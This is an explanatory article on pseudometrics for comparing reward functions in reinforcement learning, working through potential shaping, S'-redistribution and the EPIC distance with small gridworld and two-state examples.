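# Measuring the distance between reward functions: EPIC, DARD, STARC and related pseudometrics

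## Why is it hard to say how different two reward functions are?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, so it defines the task. For a board game, the rule can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For most practical tasks nobody can write such a rule, so engineers fit a reward function to data, such as expert demonstrations or human judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They then need to know how close the fitted function is to the one they wanted.

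Since 2020 several research groups have proposed formulas for the distance between two reward functions. This distance is hard to define because two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal, or assign almost the same numbers and make opposite behaviours optimal.

### The basic terms, on a floor of nine cells

A robot moves across a floor of three rows and three columns. It starts in the left cell of the middle row and should reach the right cell of the same row, where the run ends. The bottom row is an open stairwell. If the robot enters it, the robot falls and the run also ends.

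Each cell is a *state*, s, and the moves up, down, left and right are the *actions*, a. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state, s'. On a dry floor every move succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A *reward function* R(s, a, s') scores each transition from s by a to s'. Let R give 10 for entering the goal, −20 for entering the stairwell and 0 for any other move. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps after the first move by γᵗ. Here γ is 0.9. These pieces and a starting state make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard model of a task.

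A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. The direct route takes two moves with rewards 0 and 10, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour along the top row takes four moves and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. For the direct policy, it is 9 at the start and 10 at the centre cell. The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return, and a policy at the top is optimal. *Regret* is the expected return lost under one reward function by using a policy chosen with another. If the robot took the detour because its policy was chosen with another reward function, the regret under R would be 9 − 7.29 = 1.71.

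### Who needs the comparison

Researchers who test reward-learning algorithms often choose the true reward themselves and generate the training data from it. They can then use a distance to measure how much of the true reward an algorithm recovered. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also considers benchmarks where the true reward is in people's heads. A benchmark's builders could fit one proxy reward to a large body of human data, then score algorithms that learn from less data by how far their learned rewards are from the proxy.

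Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest that learned rewards can still be compared with one another and grouped into clusters. They reason that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at it. This argument is weaker the less independent the methods are, because models that share flawed data can learn similar rewards that are all wrong.

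Comparing rewards is useful for more than finding the right one. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, want to group agents, such as hockey players, by the rewards that best explain their recorded behaviour. They also propose screening candidate rewards before training agents on them.

### Subtracting one reward from the other

The obvious formula takes the difference between the two rewards on each transition, squares it, averages over some chosen distribution of transitions, and takes the square root. This is the L2 distance:

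√E[(R₁(s, a, s') − R₂(s, a, s'))²]

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use two examples to show that L2 distance is a poor measure of how different two reward functions are. Multiplying a reward function R by 100 scales every return by the same factor and leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, yet the L2 distance between R and 100R is 99 times the size of R (its L2 distance from zero). For a tiny positive number ε, εR and −εR order all policies in opposite ways, unless every policy earns the same, but the distance between them is only 2ε times the size of R.

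With ε = 0.001, the opposed pair is nearly fifty thousand times closer together than the equivalent pair. On the nine-cell floor, εR gives a reward of 0.01 for the goal and −0.02 for the stairwell. Its opposite, −εR, reverses both signs, so a robot that optimizes it steps into the stairwell.

Rescaling both rewards to a common size before subtracting would fix these two cases, but rewards can also differ harmlessly in ways other than scale. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward for some function Φ of the state, can change every number in the table without changing the optimal policies. Nor can we use the distance between the closest harmless variants of the two rewards, because it is always 0. Gleave and colleagues point out that scaling a reward down is harmless, so any two rewards have variants arbitrarily close to zero, and therefore to each other.

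### Checking the reward on held-out data

The standard way to check a fitted model in machine learning is to hold back some data and see how well the model predicts it. This check can miss errors in a reward function because the test data come from a fixed source, while an agent that optimizes the reward changes its behaviour and so visits transitions that the source seldom or never produced. Skalse and colleagues' main objection is that good accuracy on a test set does not guarantee accuracy on those transitions.

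McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed this in a world of two rooms joined by a small doorway. The true reward paid the agent for staying in the inner room. The agent that gathered the training data mostly stayed there, so the data included little about the outer room. The neural networks trained to predict the reward sometimes gave the outer room spuriously high values. A test set from the same source would have contained few of the transitions the networks got wrong. When the researchers froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, some did better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures in this environment.

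Held-out accuracy is nevertheless the usual measure of reward models, the learned functions that score a language model's answers during training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward model four answers to a prompt and, in most of its categories, counts how often the one correct answer gets the highest score. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results on a mild form of optimization, in which the reward model only picks the best of 16 ready-made answers. The score predicted the results of full reinforcement learning less well. In training runs with 17 reward models, it separated the poor ones from the rest, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high scorers did badly, mostly where the reward model and the language model had different base models. The weaker prediction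 for reinforcement learning fits the worry about shifting behaviour, though the mismatch in base models is a more specific cause and probably accounts for much of it.

Later results support this. *R-Align* (2026) describes two training runs that started from the same language model and used reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one language model kept improving on outside tests and the other collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and found that the correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. (Their "true" reward was another reward model, so the exact figures deserve some caution.) They offer a reason unrelated to unfamiliar data, which is that accuracy counts every wrong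 ranking as equally bad, even though an overrated answer does little harm if its score is still below the average for the language model's current outputs. Adjusting the accuracy measure for this usually raised the correlation, but it stayed under 0.4.

### Training a policy and scoring it

One way to compare reward functions by the behaviour they produce is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, after the term for a recorded run of a policy, and it was the usual practice when they wrote. It takes a lot of computation, because each reward needs its own training run. It can also be dangerous. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that trying out an experimental policy is often not an option in driving or medicine.

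A bad score is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the learned reward is wrong or the training algorithm failed to optimize a good one. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. Skalse and colleagues also object that a purely empirical test is no use to someone trying to prove in advance that a reward-learning algorithm will work.

Good scores can also be misleading, which is the more serious fault. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, and the rollout method detects no error. If the way to A is blocked, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

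The same thing can happen on the nine-cell floor without blocking anything. Suppose the learned reward gives 10 for the goal and 0 for everything else, because no robot in the training data ever fell. On a dry floor it leads to the direct route, just as R does, and regret is zero. If the floor is wet, each move to the right along the middle row has a 1 in 20 chance of sliding the robot into the stairwell. Under the learned reward the direct route is still worth 0.95² × 9 ≈ 8.12, more than the 7.29 of the detour, so the robot still takes it. Under R the risk of falling lowers the expected value of the direct route by another 1 + 0.855, to about 6.27, so the detour would have been better. The regret is now about 1.02, although the learned reward has not changed.

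Gleave and colleagues built a similar pair of rewards, Path and Cliff, on a grid of the same size. The two have the same optimal policy when moves are certain. When the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, away from a drop with a penalty of 4. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, describe a learned reward that still trained a good policy in a gridworld where a second goal block distorted its outputs. In a modified world, the same reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

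When an algorithm trains a policy and a reward side by side, the rollout method can be shortened by skipping the retraining and scoring the existing policy. This takes less compute but is a less reliable test of the reward. Gleave and colleagues tried it with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm of this type, in a maze where training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19. The policies trained alongside two learned rewards did about as well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. McKinney and colleagues later found that the two kinds of score can even move in opposite directions. In a simulated running task, giving the original agent more training between rounds of data collection raised its own return but lowered that of agents trained afterwards on the learned reward. They suspect that the better agent filled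 the data with good behaviour, so the reward model had few examples of the bad or middling behaviour a new agent starts with.

### What kind of distance would do

These failures leave the option of comparing the two functions directly, with a formula that ignores harmless differences. Such a formula cannot be a metric in the mathematician's sense, since a metric gives distance zero only to identical objects, and R and 100R should have distance zero. The right notion is a *pseudometric*: a function d that assigns a non-negative number to each pair of objects and satisfies, for all x, y and z,

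- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric can be zero between two different reward functions, but it still satisfies the triangle inequality, which makes a proxy reward useful in a benchmark. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Finding this bound doesn't require querying the true reward again, which would take a lot of resources.

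However, these conditions are weak, since a function that assigns zero to every pair of rewards meets all of them. A useful distance must also be related to regret, so that a small value means little is lost by optimizing one reward in place of the other. Even such a distance doesn't measure ease of training. Shang and colleagues point out that a change to the reward can slow learning while preserving the policy ordering.

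Four proposals of this kind have appeared. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which was, as far as they knew, the first method to compare rewards quantitatively without training a policy. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the transition dynamics. Skalse and colleagues introduced Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of pseudometrics, in 2023. In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which is meant for data that cover only a few of the possible transitions.

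## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged?

Three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the ranking of policies. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same number λ > 0. Potential shaping adds a term that depends on a transition's start and end states and cancels out along a trajectory. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

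Scaling a reward leaves behaviour unchanged because it multiplies every return by the same positive constant λ, as when R becomes 100R. S'-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged only while the transition dynamics stay the same.

### Potential shaping

Engineers often add small rewards to guide an agent through a task whose real reward comes late. On the nine-cell floor, they might give the robot a bonus of 3 each time it enters the centre cell, which is on the way to the goal. The direct route then has a return of 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But a robot that steps in and out of the centre forever collects the bonus on every second move, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8, so the best policy now never reaches the goal.

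Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where the potential function Φ assigns a number to each state. To pay the same bonus of 3 in this form, let Φ be 10/3 at the centre cell and 0 elsewhere. Entering the centre adds 0.9 × 10/3 = 3. Leaving it subtracts 10/3, which is worth 3 after one more step of discounting, so stepping in and out gains nothing. The direct route returns 3 + 0.9 × (10 − 10/3) = 9, exactly as it did without the bonus.

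The same cancellation happens for any Φ. The shaping terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the sum, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and keeps the policies in the same order.

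Potential shaping lowers the value of each state s by Φ(s) under every policy. It lowers the expected return of every action in s by the same amount, so the advantage of one action over another is unchanged (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

The proof doesn't use the transition dynamics, so shaping is harmless whether the floor is wet or dry. But it does require the shaping to use the same discount factor as the robot. Suppose the engineers design a potential of 100 for the centre cell with γ = 0.9, but the robot discounts at 0.8. Entering the centre adds 90, and leaving one step later subtracts 100, which is discounted to 80, so each visit adds a net 10. Shuttling in and out forever returns 10/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 27.8, while the direct route returns only 90 + 0.8 × (10 − 100) = 18. Skalse and Abate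 (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a mismatch can change the optimal policies in any environment where the choice of action affects what happens next. They call this quite surprising, because people usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential, Φ = c/(γ − 1), because γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the potential is −10, so every return rises by 10, the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …. The potential is undefined without discounting (γ = 1), and Gleave and colleagues note that a constant shift then makes the value function diverge.

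People rely on this guarantee in practice. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a small model to judge which of two images is closer to a described goal, then train a potential function on its answers. Many of the answers may be wrong. These errors can slow learning, but they cannot change which policies are optimal, because the answers affect the reward only through the potential.

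### Tasks that end

The proof assumed that trajectories go on forever. On the nine-cell floor, the run stops at the goal or in the stairwell, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the sum. This term can make one ending more rewarding than another, or a late ending more rewarding than an early one. Φ must be zero in every terminal state to rule this out. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to Grześ (2017). They explain that shaping subtracts on each move the potential it added on the move before, so the potential added on the last move is never subtracted. They also apply the condition to training runs that engineers cut off after a fixed number of steps.

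A constant shift violates this condition, since its potential c/(γ − 1) is the same everywhere, including at the goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every move on the floor, the direct route returns 9 + 2 + 1.8 = 12.8. Wandering forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot never finishes. The shift would be harmless only if the robot kept collecting 2 per step after reaching the goal. Gleave and colleagues assume endless trajectories, and EPIC ignores constant shifts, so someone who uses it on a task that ends should check for such shifts separately.

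### Is any other bonus safe?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any additive term F(s, a, s') that cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), there are some reward R and some transition dynamics for which adding F changes the optimal policies. In the version Gleave and colleagues cite, R and R + F have no optimal policy in common.

For example, suppose F gives 1 more for action a than for action b on the way from s to the same next state s'. If both actions lead to s' with certainty and R gives 0.5 more for b, the agent should take b under R but a under R + F.

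The converse is about what F does to some reward, not about every pair of rewards. Scaling and shaping are enough for two rewards to agree under all dynamics, but they are not strictly necessary. Skalse and Abate give a pair that differ by more than scaling and shaping and still agree under all dynamics. There are two states, and under the first reward function, taking action a₁ in state s₁ earns a reward of 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂. Everything else earns 0. The second reward function swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Whatever the dynamics, taking a₁ in s₁ has a positive expected reward under both functions, and nothing else is rewarded. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take a₁ in s₁, with later occasions counting for less.

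### S'-redistribution

Two reward functions differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')]

where the next state S' follows the transition dynamics. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with probability 1/2 each, and the run ends in either. One reward function pays 2 for reaching x and 0 for reaching y, which we can write as (2, 0). Another pays (1, 1). Both give the action an expected reward of 1. The agent has to choose the action before it knows the outcome, so the expected return of every policy is the same under both. (The returns of single trajectories do differ, since the first function pays 2 or 0 where the second always pays 1. An agent that cared about risk as well as the average would not find the change harmless.)

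S'-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition, because an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing to the average. On the dry floor each move has only one possible outcome, so this is the only kind of change S'-redistribution allows there. We can change R so that a robot that moves right and slides into the stairwell gets 0, while one that steps down into it still gets −20. Nothing slides on a dry floor, so all policies keep their old returns. On the wet floor, the changed reward function has no penalty for sliding into the stairwell, so the robot takes the direct route, with the same regret as in the earlier example. The learned reward in that example was wrong about every fall, whereas this one gives the same ordering of all policies as R in the dry environment.

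Such differences are common in learned rewards because the training data often can't rule them out. Many algorithms that learn from demonstrations assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who makes mistakes but takes better actions with higher probability. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that even unlimited data from such an expert determine the reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Human comparisons between pieces of trajectories can be more informative. If the errors follow a similar Boltzmann model, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones. This result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are.

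The reward functions (2, 0) and (1, 1) are no longer equivalent if the probabilities change. If the action now leads to x with probability 0.9, its expected reward is 1.8 under (2, 0) and still 1 under (1, 1). Suppose the agent also has an alternative action that always gives a reward of 1.4 and ends the run. At even odds, it should take the alternative under both functions. When the probability of x is 0.9, it should still take the alternative under (1, 1), but it should take the original action under (2, 0).

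Larger disagreements are possible. The rewards (11, −9) and (−9, 11) also average 1 at even odds, but when x has probability 0.9 their expected values are 9 and −7. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that for any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, some S'-redistribution of the true reward in the old environment produces them for all the actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. A learned reward that is equivalent to the true one in training can therefore be arbitrarily wrong after deployment.

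This is a worst case, and it requires extreme rewards when the dynamics change only slightly. Moving the probability of x from 0.5 to 0.9 shifts the expected value of (11, −9) by 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the probability moved only to 0.51, the two rewards would have to differ by 800 to produce the same shift. Skalse and Abate expect that similar dynamics will usually give similar orderings, but they leave that case to later work.

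S'-redistribution is possible only when R depends on the next state. If a reward function depends on s and a alone, the shaping term has to use the expected potential of the next state. It becomes γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s), which depends on the dynamics.

### Three meanings of "the same behaviour"

Two reward functions are equivalent in the weakest sense if they have the same optimal policies in one given environment. A stricter requirement is that they order all policies the same way in that environment, so that if one policy has a higher expected return than another under R₁, it also does under R₂. One can also require the same optimal policies under all transition dynamics, which matters if the agent will work in a different environment from the one it trained in.

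Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and still order other policies differently. On the dry floor, R has the same optimal policies as the learned reward that gives 10 for the goal and 0 for everything else. Consider two bad policies. The first shuttles between the start and the centre cell forever, and its return is 0 under both reward functions. The second chooses at the start, with equal probability, between taking the direct route and stepping into the stairwell. Its expected return is 4.5 under the learned reward and 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.5 under R, so it is better than the first policy under the learned reward but worse under R.

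This matters because reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy in practice. Under the learned reward, a half-trained robot that still falls every second time would score as an improvement. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies.

### When do two rewards have the same ordering?

Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions have the same policy ordering in an environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, applied in any order. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition dynamics. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. Skalse and colleagues restate it as Proposition 1 of *STARC*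 and build their distance on it.

We have already seen that the three transformations preserve the ordering. The harder half of the proof is that nothing else does. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for doing so. The expected return of the policy is then

J = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. Two reward functions with the same r differ by S'-redistribution and nothing more, so we only need to find out which changes to r preserve the ordering.

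For a fixed reward function, J is linear in d(s, a). If there are |S| states and |A| actions, the values of d for policies that give every action positive probability fill an open region of a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Two linear functions J₁ and J₂ can rank all the points of such a region identically only if J₁ = αJ₂ + β for some constants α > 0 and β. Scaling the second reward function by α produces the factor, and shaping adds the constant.

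By linear algebra, the changes to r that leave J the same for every policy form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. Shaping is such a change if the potential averages zero over the starting states, and the shaping changes that meet this condition also form a space of |S| − 1 dimensions. This second space lies inside the first and has the same dimension, so the two are equal and there is no fourth kind of harmless change.

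### Why sharing the optimal policies is a looser condition

To keep only the optimal policies, we can change the reward function much more freely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the permitted changes. Choose any function Ψ of the state to serve as the new optimal value function. Then choose any rewards R₂ that satisfy, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

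with equality exactly for those actions that were optimal under R₁. The optimal actions must reach the value Ψ(s), but every other action only has to fall short of it, by any amount. Changing the reward for a fall from −20 to 0 is a change of this kind. On the dry floor, stepping into the stairwell falls 29 short of the best action at the start under R and 9 short under the learned reward, and it is a mistake under both.

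In a world with two states and two actions, the optimal choice in each state is the first action, the second, or either. There are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 possible sets of optimal policies, but infinitely many possible policy orderings. A measure based only on optimal policies could sort all the reward functions in such a world into only nine groups, and it would not reflect how bad the other policies are.

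None of the four distances uses this loosest condition. EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by scaling and shaping, a condition that guarantees the same optimal policies for all transition dynamics and starting states. *STARC* notes that DARD's canonicalization, like EPIC's, removes only potential shaping. SRRD also targets shaping and scale. STARC removes S'-redistribution as well, so its distance is zero exactly when two reward functions have the same policy ordering in the given environment.

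For the action with even odds, STARC therefore puts (2, 0) and (1, 1) at distance zero, while EPIC puts them at a positive distance. STARC is better if the odds will stay even, and EPIC is safer if they might change. Even when the odds might change, EPIC's condition is a little too strict, because it also separates Skalse and Abate's pair with the swapped rewards, which agree under all dynamics.

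## How does EPIC compute a distance?

To compare two reward functions, EPIC first rewrites each one in a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate over a set of transitions and converts the correlation into a distance between 0 and 1.

### A world with two states

EPIC's calculation is short enough to do by hand in a world with two states, 1 and 2. The agent can stay or go to the other state, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward depends only on the agent's state before and after it acts, so four numbers describe a reward function.

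| Move | R_A | R_B | R_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R_A gives 1 for every move that ends in state 2, so the agent should go there and stay. R_B is R_A shaped with the potential Φ(1) = 0, Φ(2) = 2. This shaping adds 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 to the reward for moving from 1 to 2 and subtracts 2 from the reward for moving from 2 to 1. R_C gives 1 only for moving from 1 to 2, so an agent in state 2 should return to state 1 and cross again, while under R_A and R_B it should stay. The distance between R_A and R_B should therefore be zero, and R_C should be a positive distance from both.

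### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward function R as

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The lower-case letters stand for the transition whose reward we are rewriting. The capital letters are random variables. S and S' are independent draws from a distribution over states, D_S, and A is a draw from a distribution over actions, D_A. The user chooses both distributions, which are uniform in the two-state example.

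The formula is easier to read with a shorthand. Let m(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] be the mean reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and let M be the average of m over D_S. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

The term γm(s') − m(s) is potential shaping with m as the potential, and the constant −γM is also potential shaping when γ is below 1. C(R) therefore has the same optimal policies as R.

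Each term cancels one effect of any shaping already in R. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, which lowers both R(s, a, s') and m(s) by Φ(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. Shaping also adds γΦ(s') to the reward for arriving in s', but it lowers m(s') by Φ(s'), so adding γm(s') cancels the gain. These cancellations leave a constant, which subtracting γM removes.

To prove this, let R' be R shaped by Φ, and let φ be the average of Φ over D_S. The mean reward for leaving s becomes

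m'(s) = m(s) + γφ − Φ(s)

and the average of m' is M' = M + γφ − φ. Substituting these into the canonical form gives

C(R')(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[m(s') + γφ − Φ(s')] − [m(s) + γφ − Φ(s)] − γ[M + γφ − φ]

The terms in Φ(s') cancel, and so do the terms in Φ(s). The terms in φ add up to γ²φ − γφ − γ²φ + γφ = 0, which leaves C(R).

The proof uses the same average φ for S and S'. Nyanhongo and colleagues point out that if the two had different distributions, a residue of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')] would remain. This alone would not affect the Pearson distance, because the residue is the same for every transition and adding a constant leaves the distance unchanged. It becomes a problem when the sampled states vary from one transition to the next.

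In the two-state example, m(1), m(2) and M are all 0.5 under R_A, so the canonical reward for moving from 1 to 2 is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under R_B, m(1) is 1, m(2) is −1 and M is 0, and the same move gets 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5 again. In the order of the table, the full results are

- C(R_A) = C(R_B) = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)
- C(R_C) = (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125).

In each list, the two canonical rewards for leaving state 1 add up to zero, and so do the two for leaving state 2. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues use this property to describe the canonical form without a formula, as the shaped and shifted version of R whose mean reward leaving every state is zero. There is only one such version. If adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + c to C(R) left all these means at zero, then γφ − Φ(s) + c would be zero for every s, where φ is the mean of Φ(s'). Φ would then be the same in every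 state, so the added term would be a constant with mean zero and must itself be zero. Because C(R) is a shaped and shifted version of R, two reward functions share a canonical form only if they differ by shaping and a constant.

If the reward depends only on the next state, as R_A does, m is the same everywhere and the canonical form is R minus its mean. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this to test rewards computed by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The CLIP rewards depend only on the state reached, and the true rewards in the paper's tasks depend only on whether that state is a goal state, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

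The choice of D_S and D_A matters because one wrong reward enters the averages m and M, and through them the canonical rewards of other transitions. Suppose the reward for a single transition from x by action u to x' changes by λ > 0. Gleave and colleagues prove that the terms added by canonicalization then change by at most

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x')

With 100 states, four actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025λ. If D_S instead assigned probability 1/2 to x' and D_A assigned probability 1/2 to u, the value would be at least 0.25λ, a hundred times more. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend distributions that spread their probability widely.

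Since S' is independent of s and a, the averages include moves that the environment may not allow, such as choosing to stay in state 1 but arriving in state 2. This is harmless in the example because the rewards ignore the action. Gleave and colleagues consider including such moves an advantage in general, because an impossible move may become possible where the agent is deployed. Wulfe and colleagues object that learned rewards are often inaccurate on these moves.

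### Comparing the canonical forms

The second stage takes transitions from a coverage distribution D and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical rewards C(R₁) and C(R₂) on them. The EPIC distance is

D_EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

To compute a correlation, we subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to a variable or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change ρ. Canonicalization preserves scale, since C(λR) = λC(R), and the correlation then removes it. R and 100R are therefore at distance 0. Multiplying one variable by a negative number reverses the sign of ρ, so εR and −εR are at distance 1, however small ε is. The L2 distance wrongly puts R and 100R far apart, and εR and −εR close together when ε is small.

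The canonical rewards for R_A and R_C have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.280, and the product of the two rewards averages 0.0625. This gives ρ = 0.0625/(0.5 × 0.280) ≈ 0.447 and a distance of 0.53. R_A and R_B have identical canonical forms, so their distance is 0. Without the first stage, the results would be quite different.

| Pair | Pearson distance of raw rewards | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
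| R_A and R_B | 0.38 | 0 |
| R_B and R_C | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| R_A and R_C | 0.46 | 0.53 |

On the raw rewards, R_B is closer to R_C, which calls for different behaviour, than to R_A, which is equivalent to it.

Skalse and colleagues give another way to write the distance. Divide each canonical form by its own L2 size, take the L2 distance between the results, and halve it. The division gives (−1, 1, −1, 1) for R_A and about (−1.34, 1.34, 0.45, −0.45) for R_C. The L2 distance between these lists is 1.05, and half of that is 0.53, as before. So EPIC first removes the shaping, then rescales both rewards to a common size and subtracts. The two formulas agree when D draws s, a and s' independently from D_S, D_A and D_S, because the canonical rewards then average zero. With other coverage distributions the averages may not be zero, and the formulas can then differ because the Pearson formula also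 subtracts the means.

The L2 form also shows why EPIC is a pseudometric. The L2 distance between the centred and rescaled canonical rewards obeys the triangle inequality, and halving all the distances preserves it. Symmetry and a zero distance from each reward to itself follow directly from the formula.

A distance of 1 means that the canonical forms of two rewards are exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards have ρ = 0 and a distance of √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses EPIC to follow reward functions through several rounds of redesign, reports distances of 0.65 and 0.74 from a reference reward to random ones in two groups of simulated control tasks. The distance of 0.53 between R_A and R_C is therefore closer to that of unrelated rewards than to that of equivalent ones. Distance also rises quickly as the correlation falls below 1, and a correlation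 of 0.98 already gives a distance of 0.1.

The distance is undefined if either canonical reward is constant on the sampled transitions, because its standard deviation is then zero. Rewards in states that neither D nor D_S includes have no effect on the result. A distance of zero guarantees equivalence only when D covers every transition. Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper bound on regret that shrinks with the distance and depends on what D covers.

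### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small world, we can compute all the averages exactly. With many states or continuous ones, Gleave and colleagues estimate them from two batches of samples. The batch B_V contains N_V transitions from the coverage distribution D, and these are the transitions on which the correlation compares the rewards. The batch B_M contains N_M pairs (x, u) of a state and an action, drawn independently from D_S and D_A, and serves only to estimate the averages in the canonical form. For each transition in B_V, the estimate is

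C(R)(s, a, s') ≈ R(s, a, s') + (γ/N_M) Σ R(s', u, x) − (1/N_M) Σ R(s, u, x)

where both sums run over the pairs in B_M and x plays the part of the random next state. The term −γM is missing because it is constant and can't affect the correlation. Leaving it out also saves work, since estimating it takes a double sum with N_M² terms. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses the same scheme and calls the two batches Pearson samples and canonical samples.

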